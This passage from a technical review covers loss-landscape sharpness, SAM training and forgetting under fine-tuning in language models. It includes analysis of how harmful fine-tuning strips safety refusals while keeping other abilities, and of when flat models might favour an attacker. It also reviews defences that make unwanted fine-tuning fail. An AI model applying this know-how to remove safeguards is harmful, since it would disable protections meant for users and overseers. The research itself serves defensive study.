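The linear theory also covers fine-tuning, where it predicts the forgetting but not the failure to learn RTE and TREC. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the pre-training task and 3 in the new task. If the network learned this feature during pre-training, fine-tuning moves it to 3, which adds (3 − 1)² = 4 to the pre-training loss. If pre-training stopped before the network learned the feature, the feature stays at zero during fine-tuning and adds only 1. The longer-trained network therefore forgets more, but it fits the new task better, because the missing feature adds 9 to the other network's loss on that task.

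An attacker who fine-tunes an overtrained model may therefore be able to teach it the harmful task as easily as ever, but the model may lose some general ability in the process. The same sensitivity could also make safeguards easier to remove. The experiments measured general abilities and instruction following but not safeguards, so we can't tell from them which effect matters more.

### Random directions and harmful ones

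Chen and colleagues found basins within which random noise hardly changes a model's benchmark scores. These basins were wider in larger models. The scores of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters instead declined smoothly as the noise increased. The main models in the study were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B, which were tested on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. The study measured safety with AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse.

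The basins also differed between abilities. In Llama and Qwen, safety and general knowledge withstood about the same amount of noise, while coding failed with less. In Mistral, safety failed with much less noise than general knowledge did. For Qwen2.5-7B, a statistical test on sampled directions gave 99% confidence that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight leaves the safety score unchanged in over 90% of random directions.

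Chen and colleagues found the most damaging direction by taking gradient steps to raise the loss, keeping its length equal to that of the random directions. A model can easily withstand random noise and still break along this direction, because random noise has almost no component along any one harmful direction.

Fine-tuning is neither random nor designed to do as much damage as possible. Chen and colleagues took the difference between Qwen2.5-7B's weights before and after fine-tuning, rescaled it to the length of the random noise, and moved the model different distances along that line. They compared three kinds of fine-tuning:

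- **Further training by Qwen's developer.** The direction to an official long-context version of the model behaved much like a random one.
- **One pass through Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset.** The basin was narrower, so movement in this direction did more damage than random noise of the same length.
- **Ten steps on harmful AdvBench examples.** Safety collapsed quickly, but mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up about as well as they did under random noise.

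Chen and colleagues describe harmful fine-tuning as moving the model in nearly the worst direction. But the worst direction they found destroyed every ability, while harmful fine-tuning mainly removed the safeguards, which an attacker would much prefer.

They also prove a bound on how far a benchmark score can fall. It applies to a model that has fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation s added to its weights before use. If this noisy model scores p on average and fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance D, the new average score is at least

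Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/s),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The bound holds for any fine-tuning method and any data, including an attacker's.

The guaranteed distance is tiny, though. Chen and colleagues report an average safety score of at least 0.9 for Qwen2.5-7B with s = 0.003, so the guarantee falls to 0.5 once D reaches about 0.004. A single step of Adam at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ can move 7 billion weights a distance of about 0.8, which is about 200 times as far. The noise has a length of about 250. The theorem is correct, but it can't explain why a model survives ordinary fine-tuning.

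Chen and colleagues also found that the basin widens as pre-training continues, and suggest that overtraining might make a model more robust. The noise tests on the small OLMo-style models seem to contradict this, but they measured perplexity rather than benchmark scores and scaled the noise differently. A benchmark answer stays correct until noise makes a wrong answer more likely, so a model that becomes more confident can tolerate more noise on benchmarks even while its perplexity becomes more sensitive to it. The benchmark score may be more relevant for a safeguard that depends on whether the model refuses, but I would trust perplexity more for detecting a subtle loss of general ability.

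### Fine-tuned behaviour that later training erases

Most of these measurements concern abilities from pre-training. Safeguards usually come from later fine-tuning and can be especially easy to undo. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (Poppi and Lukas, 2026) describes how training on harmless data can weaken safeguards and bring back abilities that unlearning had suppressed.

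*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* (2026) studies fine-tuning in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The model first trains on a mixture of pre-training text and a narrow fine-tuning dataset, whose share of the mixture is called its "concentration". It then trains on pre-training text alone, which gradually erases the fine-tuned behaviour.

At each step of the second stage, the study splits the change in the fine-tuning loss into two parts. The first-order part depends on the slope of that loss and is harmful when the gradients for the two kinds of data conflict. The second-order part comes from curvature along the step, as in the estimate ½ΔᵀHΔ.

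A small example shows how the second part can dominate. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is ½(100x² + y²) and the model is at x = 0, y = 1, where the gradient is (0, 1). Suppose also that the gradient of the pre-training loss is (10, 1). Both gradients have a y-component of 1, so they do not conflict. But a step on the pre-training loss with a learning rate of 0.01 moves x by −0.1 and y by −0.01. The movement in y lowers the fine-tuning loss by about 0.01, while the movement in x raises it by 0.5.

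In Pythia-70M, the curvature part became more important as the concentration of fine-tuning data rose, and curvature along the direction of the later updates rose steadily too. Curvature could therefore erase the new behaviour even when the gradients didn't conflict. This may help explain why mixing pre-training text into fine-tuning makes the results last longer.

This measurement is more direct than most of the evidence on existing models, because it tracks the actual change in loss at each step and uses the curvature along the path the weights take. But the experiment varied the data, which changes more than curvature, and Pythia-70M is tiny. The finding applies to behaviour of any kind, so a safeguard added by narrow fine-tuning and harmful behaviour added by an attacker may both be fragile for this reason.

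### A theory of alignment collapse

Harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when its gradient is initially unrelated to them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that curvature gradually steers the weights towards directions that matter for safety. They measure a model's safety by the probability it gives to ideal responses, and assume that its output distribution exactly matches the ideal one before fine-tuning. Under this assumption, the Hessian of the safety loss equals the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the model's output probabilities change as its weights change.

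Their "alignment instability condition" has three parts:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** A small number of directions contain almost all of the safety loss's curvature.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The fine-tuning gradient starts almost perpendicular to these sensitive directions.
3. **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the fine-tuning gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. The strength of this turn, after weighting by the curvature of the safety loss, is at least γ.

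The paper proves two theorems for gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The first is that the safety loss rises at least in proportion to the squared distance moved into the sensitive directions, apart from higher-order errors. The second is that this distance grows roughly with t² early in training, where the training time t corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Squaring t² gives the paper's main prediction, that the safety loss grows with the fourth power of training time.

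For example, let the fine-tuning loss be −x − 2xy and the safety loss be 50y², with the weights starting at x = y = 0. At first, fine-tuning changes only x, which doesn't affect the safety loss. As x grows, the fine-tuning loss develops a slope along y. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about t², so the safety loss is about 50t⁴. It rises from 0.005 at t = 0.1 to 0.08 at t = 0.2, a sixteenfold increase. A safeguard that decays this way would seem stable at first and then fail quickly.

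However, the fourth-power law doesn't always follow from the two theorems. The first theorem allows an error proportional to the cube of the total distance moved. That distance grows with t, so the error can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ early in training. A counterexample uses the same fine-tuning loss with a safety loss of 50(y + y² − x²)². This safety loss has the same curvature at the starting point and meets all three conditions, but it stays at exactly zero throughout training because the weights follow the curved region where it is zero.

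The law holds early in training if the safety loss is exactly quadratic and the fine-tuning gradient starts exactly perpendicular to the sensitive directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues call the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable" under their conditions, which is too strong. I think the theory is more useful as a description of one way safeguards can fail, because it shows that checking only the gradient at the start of fine-tuning isn't enough.

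Their experiments test some parts of the theory. They estimated the Fisher matrix for individual weight matrices in Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, using 100 safe responses and compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, as the first condition requires. This result is less striking if each response contributes one gradient, because the estimate can then have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, whatever the true matrix looks like.

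They also fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score for each fine-tuned model. The score is essentially ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the change in the weights and F is the estimated Fisher matrix. Another language model rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

Fine-tuning all of LLaMA's weights on harmless datasets such as GSM8K raised its harmfulness from 1.11 to between 1.38 and 1.77. Datasets of bad medical advice and risky financial advice raised it to between 3.65 and 3.82, and openly harmful data raised it to 4.51. Overlap scores were also higher for the bad-advice and openly harmful datasets than for the harmless ones. The exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples, selected for their gradients, which raised harmfulness to 3.70 without a clearly higher overlap score.

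The relationship was much weaker with LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Two of the LoRA runs on LLaMA left harmfulness at 1.10, so some fine-tuning did no measurable damage. The overlap score also grows with the square of the update's length, so a dataset can score highly just because it moves the weights farther.

Springer, Lee and colleagues didn't measure curvature coupling, which would have taken too much computation. They also didn't test whether the safety loss grows with the fourth power of training time. The parts of the theory that distinguish it from the simpler estimate ½ΔᵀHΔ are still untested.

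### Sharper models do not always forget more

*No Free Efficiency* (2026) compares sharpness and forgetting in three mathematics models with 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was trained with a conventional pipeline. SimpleRL and PRIME come from simplified pipelines that apply reinforcement learning without first training on example answers. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned all three with LoRA on IMDB, a collection of film reviews, then retested them on mathematics.

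Sharpness here is the rise in loss after five small steps in a direction that increases the loss. It was measured on mathematics problems, so it describes the ability that the models might forget. The scores below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Sharpness on GSM8K | Sharpness on MATH 500 | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 0.06 | 0.04 | 56.1 | 55.2 |
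| SimpleRL | 0.91 | 0.52 | 53.9 | 47.5 |
| PRIME | 0.56 | 0.50 | 53.7 | 20.8 |

Instruct, the conventional model, was the flattest and forgot least, which fits the case for flatness. But SimpleRL lost about 6 points and PRIME about 33, even though SimpleRL was sharper on both tests. Liu and colleagues found the same order when they rounded the weights to four bits, which changes them without any training. Instruct lost 0.1 points, SimpleRL 2.1 and PRIME 5.9. This measure of sharpness separates Instruct from the other two models, but it doesn't predict how much each of those two will forget.

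Sharpness is also only loosely linked to other kinds of vulnerability. An automated search for prompts that bypass safeguards succeeded on 92% of harmful requests with Instruct, 100% with SimpleRL and 99% with PRIME. In one comparison, a face-recognition model trained on 3,000 selected images was flatter than one trained on all the images (0.130 against 0.155) but withstood fewer steps of an attack on its inputs. Liu and colleagues don't report how well each model learned from the film reviews, so PRIME may have forgotten more partly because its weights moved farther.

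### Other explanations for the same results

Lower learning rates, rather than extra training text, could account for part of the greater fragility of later OLMo-1B checkpoints. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Models whose learning rate stayed constant after warmup did better after fine-tuning than models whose rate decayed, even when they had done worse before it. They also ended up in flatter regions of the loss landscape. Lower learning rates can't explain the trend in the smaller models of Springer, Goyal and colleagues, because those models all ended with a learning rate of zero.

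Even in those small models, longer training changes more than sharpness. A model trained on more text has learned rarer facts and patterns, which might be easy to lose at any level of sharpness. Its weights may also have grown. In the linear theory, the damage from noise is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, plus a constant, so larger weights fully account for the greater sensitivity. In real networks, larger weights can instead reduce sensitivity. If a normalization layer follows a weight matrix, doubling the matrix leaves the output unchanged and roughly halves the effect of a given amount of noise. The noise tests scaled the noise to the initial weights, so they can't separate changes in curvature from changes in weight size. Adaptive sharpness, which scales each perturbation to the current weight, would partly correct for this.

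Update size is another possible cause. Two models fine-tuned at the same learning rate can move different distances in weight space, so the more fragile model may simply have moved farther. Measuring the distance and the curvature along the path would show how much each contributes, but most of these studies report only the learning rate and the final scores.

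## Experiments with training for flat minima

The models in these comparisons differed in sharpness by accident. Training a model to have a flatter loss gives stronger evidence, because researchers can compare it with an otherwise similar model. Researchers first developed such training methods to make networks more accurate on new data, and only recently tried using them to reduce the damage from fine-tuning.

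### The flat-minimum hypothesis

A large network can fit its training data with many different settings of its weights, and some of these settings do much better than others on new data. In *Flat Minima* (1997), Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that the flat ones should do better because they are simpler. Wang and Roberts describe this as an Occam's razor argument based on how much information it takes to describe a solution. In the bowl with curvatures of 100 and 1, keeping the loss below 0.005 requires x to be within 0.01 of the minimum when y is exactly right, but y only has to be within 0.1 when x is exactly right. So x needs one more decimal place than y, and a network whose loss is flat in most directions has a shorter description.

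Another argument starts from the fact that the loss on new data differs slightly from the loss on the training data. If the minimum for new data lies 0.1 away from the training minimum, a network at the training minimum has an extra loss on new data of 0.5 when the curvature in that direction is 100, and 0.005 when the curvature is 1.

Networks trained with large batches often do worse on new data than networks trained with small ones. In 2016, Nitish Shirish Keskar and colleagues found that this drop in performance went together with sharper minima, according to a summary by Andriushchenko and colleagues. But batch size changes more than sharpness, so this was only a correlation. Yiding Jiang and colleagues later compared about 40 possible predictors of performance on new data, and one based on sharpness had the highest correlation with it. This result helped motivate a method that lowers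 sharpness directly.

### How SAM works

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced SAM. Ordinary training looks for weights w with a low loss L(w). SAM looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss, by solving

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ],

where ε is a change to the weights and ρ is the radius of the neighbourhood. Finding the exact worst point in the neighbourhood would take a separate search at every step. SAM instead treats the loss as a straight slope within the radius, which puts the worst point directly uphill. Each training step then works as follows:

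1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a batch at the current weights w.
2. Move a distance ρ uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient on the same batch at this new point.
4. Return to w and take an ordinary descent step using the gradient from the uphill point.

SGD, Adam or another optimizer can make the final update. SAM computes two gradients per update, so it takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. The exact gradient of the SAM objective also includes a Hessian-dependent term for how the uphill point shifts when w changes. Foret and colleagues drop this term to save time. When they included it in an early experiment, the results surprisingly got worse.

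The toy loss ½sx², in which s is the curvature along x, shows why this procedure flattens the loss. At x = 0.01 and s = 100, the slope with respect to s is ½x² = 0.00005, so gradient descent barely changes s. The uphill direction is almost exactly along x, so SAM with ρ = 0.1 computes the gradient at x = 0.11. The slope with respect to s is 0.00605 there, so SAM lowers the curvature 121 times as fast as gradient descent does.

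Foret and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the loss on new data is no more than the worst training loss within radius ρ of the weights, plus a term that grows with the size of the weights relative to ρ. This bound is a reason to try SAM, but it is weak evidence that flatness is what matters. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that some quantities in such bounds tend to be higher in networks that do better, the opposite of what the bounds suggest.

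### Accuracy and sharpness after SAM

Foret and colleagues tested SAM mainly on image classifiers. In the CIFAR comparisons, they trained the models without SAM for up to twice as many passes through the data, to make up for SAM's extra computation, and used the better score. The table shows the error on test images in some of their experiments.

| Network and task | Error without SAM | Error with SAM |
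|---|---|---|
| WideResNet on CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| PyramidNet on CIFAR-100 | 14.6% | 11.6% |
| ResNet-152 on ImageNet | 20.3% | 18.4% |
| EfficientNet-L2, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 11.8% | 11.4% |
| ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, 40% of training labels randomized | 31.2% | 6.6% |

SAM also let ResNet-101 benefit from longer training on ImageNet. Increasing training from 200 to 400 passes over the data raised the error from 20.9% to 22.3% without SAM, but lowered it from 19.4% to 19.0% with SAM.

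Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) reduced sharpness. In a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian was about 24 at the end of ordinary training and 1.0 at the end of training with SAM.

On large machines, Foret and colleagues split each batch into smaller groups and found a separate uphill direction for each group. Smaller groups gave better accuracy, and sharpness measured on small groups predicted performance on new data better than sharpness measured on the whole training set. This fits less well with the original idea, because the theory concerns the whole training set. Group size also affects which kind of sharpness SAM reduces. Watts and colleagues note that SAM is thought to lower the trace of the Hessian when it uses one example at a time, and the top eigenvalue when it uses the full dataset.

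### A lower stability threshold

SAM also changes the sharpness at which training becomes unstable. Long and Bartlett (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and the Edge of Stability*, worked out the new threshold for a quadratic loss. Suppose the gradient has length ‖g‖ and lies along a direction with curvature λ. Moving uphill by ρ makes the gradient steeper by a factor of 1 + ρλ/‖g‖, which has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate η by this factor. The step lowers the loss only if

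ηλ(1 + ρλ/‖g‖) < 2.

Solving for λ gives the threshold

(‖g‖/2ρ) × (√(1 + 8ρ/(η‖g‖)) − 1).

With η = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and a gradient of length 1, SAM's threshold is 40, compared with 200 for plain gradient descent. SAM's threshold keeps falling as the gradient shrinks, reaching about 14 at length 0.1. The threshold for gradient descent stays at 200 because it depends only on the learning rate.

Long and Bartlett trained a four-layer network on handwritten digits, a small image classifier on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a six-layer Transformer on text by Shakespeare. In many of these runs, the sharpness settled close to the predicted threshold. On the digits, the sharpness under SAM with ρ = 0.1 was about a tenth of that under gradient descent, with a similar training loss. SAM also reached its threshold at some learning rates where gradient descent stayed below 2/η. The flattening began early,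 while the training loss was still high, so SAM doesn't first find a good solution and then drift towards a flatter one.

SAM therefore probably holds sharpness down only while it is in use. If a later user fine-tunes with an ordinary optimizer, the stability threshold rises and progressive sharpening may resume. SAM is also probably a poor tool for an attacker who wants to flatten a deliberately sharp model, because it needs a much smaller learning rate. At a sharpness of 200, with ρ = 0.1 and a gradient of length 1, the quadratic analysis requires a learning rate below about 0.0005 for stability, compared with 0.01 for gradient descent.

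### Flat models do not always do better

The oldest objection to the flat-minimum hypothesis is that rescaling a network's weights, as Dinh and colleagues did, can make the network arbitrarily sharp without changing its outputs. Adaptive sharpness removes this problem, so Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether it predicts how well modern networks perform on new data.

They ranked networks by sharpness and by test error, then computed the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if they are reversed and near 0 if they are unrelated. If flatter minima generalize better, the correlation should be clearly positive. Among 56 image Transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, it was close to zero or negative. They also tested 50 copies of BERT, an early language model, that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same language task with different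 random seeds. Some copies did far better than others on unusual sentences, but the correlation between sharpness and error on those sentences was never above 0.04.

Another comparison used 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness did not predict their error on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but the sharper versions consistently did better on drawings and other unusual images.

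Andriushchenko and colleagues think that sharpness mostly reflects the learning rate. Large learning rates give flatter networks, and they often improve accuracy when a network starts from random weights, which would make flatness look beneficial. But a large learning rate during CLIP's fine-tuning overwrites features that the model learned from a much bigger dataset, and these features help with unusual images. The flat versions of CLIP may therefore have done worse because fine-tuning had changed them more. Sharpness was measured after fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether a model that is flat beforehand loses less.

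They then tried to recover the original result with 200 convolutional networks and 200 Transformers on CIFAR-10, keeping only those with at most 1% training error. Among convolutional networks trained with the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images), flatter ones had lower test error. Across all the convolutional networks, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on how they normalized the outputs. For the Transformers it was as low as −0.68.

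Even in a simple model, the best measure of sharpness can depend on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues study a linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest absolute value. Suppose two solutions fit the training data equally well, one with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and the other with (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The first has lower average-case sharpness (1 versus 2), but the second has lower worst-case sharpness (0.5 versus 1). Lower average-case sharpness therefore indicates the right solution if only one input really matters, while lower worst-case sharpness indicates it if all four matter equally.

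### Why SAM can work without flatness being the reason

SAM lowers sharpness and improves accuracy, but Wen, Li and Ma (2023) show in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* that the flattest networks don't always do well on new data. They studied two-layer ReLU networks and found three cases, depending on the architecture and the data. In the first, the flattest networks provably do well. In the second, some of the flattest networks do badly, and methods that minimize sharpness fail too. In the third, some of the flattest networks do badly but the methods still find ones that do well, so low sharpness can't be the whole explanation for their success.

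Some of SAM's benefits may come from changing which features a network learns. In *Minor First, Major Last*, Moon, Si and Yun (2026) trained simple linear networks on a task with a strong feature and a weak one. In a one-layer network, SAM and gradient descent reached the same solution. In a two-layer network, gradient descent came to rely on the strong feature, while SAM relied on the weak one at first and shifted to the strong one later. If training stops partway, the two methods can therefore produce networks that use different features. These networks are much simpler than a language model, but the result is a reason not to attribute every benefit of SAM to lower curvature.

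Supporters of the hypothesis reply that its critics rely on unusual cases. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) calls the counterexamples pathological and argues that sharpness and test error seem to be strongly correlated in practice, citing the gains from SAM, the study by Jiang and colleagues, and its own experiments. This reply was reasonable against constructions such as the rescaling by Dinh and colleagues, but it came before tests on modern Transformers, which people actually use and in which the correlation was weak or reversed. Researchers have also criticized Jiang and colleagues' method because averaging over many networks can hide cases where a measure fails.

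Wang and Roberts (2024) partly support both sides. They found that large learning rates improved accuracy on new data only above the stability threshold, and that the resulting instability moved networks to flatter regions. But how far the steepest directions had rotated sometimes predicted accuracy better than sharpness did.

So flatness is an unreliable guide to how a network will do on new data. Curvature is more directly linked to whether an ability survives fine-tuning, because when the weights move slightly from a minimum, the curvature along the move determines how much the loss rises.

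### Pre-training language models with SAM

Watts and colleagues tested this link by pre-training language models to reach flat minima and then fine-tuning them. They trained more than 80 OLMo-style models with 20, 60 or 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text. Their baseline was AdamW with a learning rate that rises at first and then falls slowly along a cosine curve. They tuned the baseline's learning rate to minimize its pre-training loss.

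They compared the baseline with three ways of lowering sharpness:

- **SAM**, with a radius of 0.05, AdamW as the underlying optimizer and the learning rate tuned for the baseline.
- **A higher peak learning rate**, which should limit sharpness through the edge of stability.
- **A shorter annealing period**, meaning that the learning rate stays high for longer and drops only near the end.

They then did more than 3,500 fine-tuning runs on five datasets: StarCoder (computer code), GSM8K and StackMathQA (mathematics), Tülu-3 (instruction following) and MusicPile (music). Each run lasted one pass through the data or 10 million tokens, whichever came first, with learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻². For each pre-trained model, they plotted the fine-tuning loss against the pre-training loss after fine-tuning and looked for the best combinations the model could reach. They call this the learning-forgetting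 trade-off.

The largest reported gain came from the model with 60 million parameters and 192 billion tokens of pre-training. Once both versions reached the same fine-tuning loss on StarCoder, the pre-training loss had risen by 0.5 in the AdamW version and 0.1 in the SAM version, or 80% less. These rises correspond to increases in perplexity on web text of about 65% and about 11%. SAM improved the trade-off between fine-tuning loss and pre-training loss on all five datasets, with the largest gains on StarCoder and MusicPile and the smallest on Tülu-3. Watts and colleagues suggest that Tülu-3 is closer to the pre-training text, so there is less to forget.

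SAM's advantage on StarCoder grew as pre-training went from 12 to 192 billion tokens. The AdamW models became more fragile with longer training, which Springer, Goyal and colleagues call catastrophic overtraining, and SAM delayed this effect. With the same number of tokens per parameter, SAM's advantage was also larger for models with 60 and 150 million parameters than for those with 20 million.

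These gains came even though the SAM models usually started with a similar or slightly worse pre-training loss. Watts and colleagues also compared models with the same pre-training loss, to check whether SAM just slows training down and so works like stopping early, before the model becomes fragile. The SAM models still forgot less. On StarCoder, MusicPile and StackMathQA, the AdamW models began to forget more once their pre-training loss fell to around 3.43, while the SAM models kept improving.

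SAM also used about twice as much computation for the same number of tokens. This is unlikely to explain the result, because training longer with AdamW made forgetting worse.

Watts and colleagues also fine-tuned models with elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. The SAM models still had a better trade-off than the AdamW models.

### Learning rates and compression

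Changing the learning rate schedule had similar benefits without the extra computation SAM requires. Watts and colleagues pre-trained models with 60 million parameters at peak learning rates from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³. A rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ gave the lowest pre-training loss, but the trade-off on StarCoder kept improving up to the highest rate. Annealing over the last 20% of training gave the best pre-training loss, while annealing over the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best trade-off. Yano and colleagues similarly found that models did better after fine-tuning if their learning rate had never decayed.

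People also often quantize finished models, which means rounding the weights to fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. In the 60-million-parameter models pre-trained on 24 billion tokens, rounding to 4 bits raised the pre-training loss by 0.14 with AdamW and 0.08 with SAM. At the largest token budgets, the rise was two to three times smaller with SAM. SAM models also degraded less when Watts and colleagues added random noise to their weights. Quantization and noise don't depend on a fine-tuning dataset or learning rate, so these tests show that the SAM models were less sensitive to weight changes in general.

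Since most of the fragility seemed to develop during annealing, Watts and colleagues tried using SAM only for that phase, the last 10% of training. This kept much of the benefit and added only about 10% to the computation.

### A test on a larger model

Watts and colleagues then applied late SAM to OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters that its developers had pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens. They continued training it on another 50 billion tokens, once with AdamW and once with SAM. The two versions had almost the same average score on ten benchmarks, 43.2 with AdamW and 42.9 with SAM. After fine-tuning to a similar loss on the new task, the SAM version's average score had fallen less:

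| Fine-tuning dataset | Reduction in forgetting with SAM |
|---|---|
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Tülu-3 (instruction following) | 35% |

Their account of a fourth dataset, MusicPile, is inconsistent. In their results, they describe the SAM version as more robust on all four datasets, but in their conclusion they report no improvement on MusicPile. MusicPile was one of the datasets where SAM helped the small models most, so the gains may not always carry over to larger models.

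The headline result for quantization also depends heavily on one benchmark, GSM8K. Rounding to 4 bits lowered the average score to 38.9 with AdamW and 40.6 with SAM, which Watts and colleagues describe as 40% less degradation with SAM. On GSM8K, the AdamW version fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM version from 42.5 to 35.2, which accounts for about four fifths of the gap between the two averages. On the other nine benchmarks, the SAM version scored only 0.4 points higher on average, and it scored lower on DROP, a reading comprehension test. With only one training run per method, the evidence at this scale is much weaker than the evidence from the small models.

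### Did lower curvature cause the difference?

Watts and colleagues also checked whether curvature explains the results. For 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on StarCoder, they compared the measured rise in pre-training loss with the estimate ½ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ is the actual change in the weights. The estimate was close at low fine-tuning learning rates, but usually too high at higher rates and for models with longer pre-training. It was more accurate for SAM models than for AdamW models. Curvature therefore gives a rough upper limit on forgetting in these runs.

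They then measured the curvature of the pre-training loss along Δ at a fine-tuning learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴. The curvature rose with longer pre-training in both kinds of model, but it was consistently lower and rose more slowly with SAM. Higher peak learning rates also lowered the curvature.

Watts and colleagues conclude that SAM reduces forgetting by flattening the loss in the direction of fine-tuning, rather than by making the fine-tuning updates shorter. This is plausible, since Adam moves the weights by similar amounts when the learning rate is the same. But SAM, a higher learning rate and a shorter annealing period all change training in other ways, and the models trained with SAM may have learned different features. All three lowered curvature and reduced forgetting, which makes it more likely that curvature is at least part of the cause.

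### Retaining old abilities and resisting new ones

The AdamW models, which had the sharper loss, forgot more of their existing abilities than the SAM models, even when both had learned the new task equally well. This is the best evidence so far that ordinary sharpness in the pre-training loss makes general abilities easier to lose. It doesn't rule out the defence that Rosati and colleagues propose, which aims for a sharpness so extreme that no useful learning rate is stable, because Watts and colleagues compared only models that were easy to train.

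The results also don't show that a flat model resists learning a harmful task. Watts and colleagues compare models at the same fine-tuning loss, so they measure how much each model forgets of its old tasks after it has learned the new one. An earlier workshop version of their paper reports that the SAM models reached a lower fine-tuning loss than the AdamW models could. On those datasets, the flatter models could learn more of the new task while forgetting less of the old ones.

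An attacker would want this combination, because they also need the model to stay capable. A flatter pre-training loss could let them train for longer, or at a higher learning rate, before the model loses too much general ability. Nobody has tested this with the SAM models, since all the fine-tuning datasets were harmless.

Pre-training for flat minima might make unlearning harder too, because a model that keeps its pre-training knowledge when its weights change may also keep the parts a developer wants to remove.

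Flattening the pre-training loss may not make safeguards last longer, because the safety loss has its own curvature. Suppose that fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.1 in a direction where the pre-training loss has a curvature of 1 and the safety loss has a curvature of 100. If the model starts at a minimum of both losses, the pre-training loss rises by 0.005 and the safety loss by 0.5. The model keeps nearly all of its general ability but loses much of its tendency to refuse. To protect the refusals, a developer would need to flatten the safety loss as well.

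## Experiments that raise sharpness to resist fine-tuning

Flat minima help a model keep its abilities during fine-tuning. Other researchers have tried the opposite, giving models a badly shaped loss so that unwanted fine-tuning fails. Zheng and colleagues tested this on linear models and image classifiers, and Rosati and colleagues on image generators and language models. The fine-tuning can fail because the model learns slowly or because it breaks as soon as training starts, and the results need to be read with this difference in mind.

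### Linear models

The simplest experiment used records of house sales, with 79 features per house. Zheng and colleagues divided the houses into two groups by zoning category. The useful task was to predict lot size in one group, and the "harmful" task was to predict sale price in the other. Predicting sale prices is a harmless stand-in for something that a developer wants to block.

Zheng and colleagues score a defence by its relative immunization ratio. This is the factor by which the defence multiplies the harmful task's condition number, divided by the factor for the useful task. If the condition number rises from 100 to 1,000 for the harmful task and falls from 100 to 50 for the useful task, the ratio is 10/0.5 = 20.

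Their full method, which penalizes both condition numbers during training, scored 356. It raised the harmful condition number 19-fold and cut the useful one by about the same factor. Using only the penalty for the harmful task raised the harmful condition number 90-fold, but it also raised the useful one 72-fold, so the score was just 1.2. A third version, which optimized the two condition numbers directly, scored 93, although it raised the harmful one only 1.5-fold. Almost all of its score came from making the useful task easier, so a high score doesn't always mean that the harmful task has become much harder.

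To check how fast an attacker would learn, they also trained the final classifier by gradient descent with exact line search, which picks the step size that lowers the loss most at each step. Compared with training on the raw inputs, the full method slowed learning on the harmful task and sped it up on the useful one.

Line search makes this a good test of conditioning, because a poorly chosen learning rate can't explain the delay. But line search also cancels any rescaling of the whole loss, so the result is only weak evidence about sharpness. The delay comes from unequal curvature in different directions.

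The second experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and treated recognizing each digit as a separate task. This gave 90 pairs of one useful and one harmful task. The full method achieved a ratio well above 1 for every pair, while direct optimization failed for 32 of them. On average, the full method increased the harmful task's condition number by a factor of about 6 and reduced the useful task's by a factor of about 7.

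### Image classifiers

Zheng and colleagues then applied the method to two deep networks that already classified ImageNet photographs, the convolutional network ResNet18 and a vision Transformer (ViT). They wanted the networks to resist fine-tuning on two tasks, recognizing car models and recognizing the country where a photograph was taken. They retrained only the last two convolutional blocks of ResNet18 and the last block of the ViT.

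| Network and blocked task | Harmful condition number | ImageNet condition number | Immunization ratio | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, cars | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 3.5 | 68.2% → 62.4% |
| ResNet18, countries | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 8.7 | 68.2% → 65.0% |
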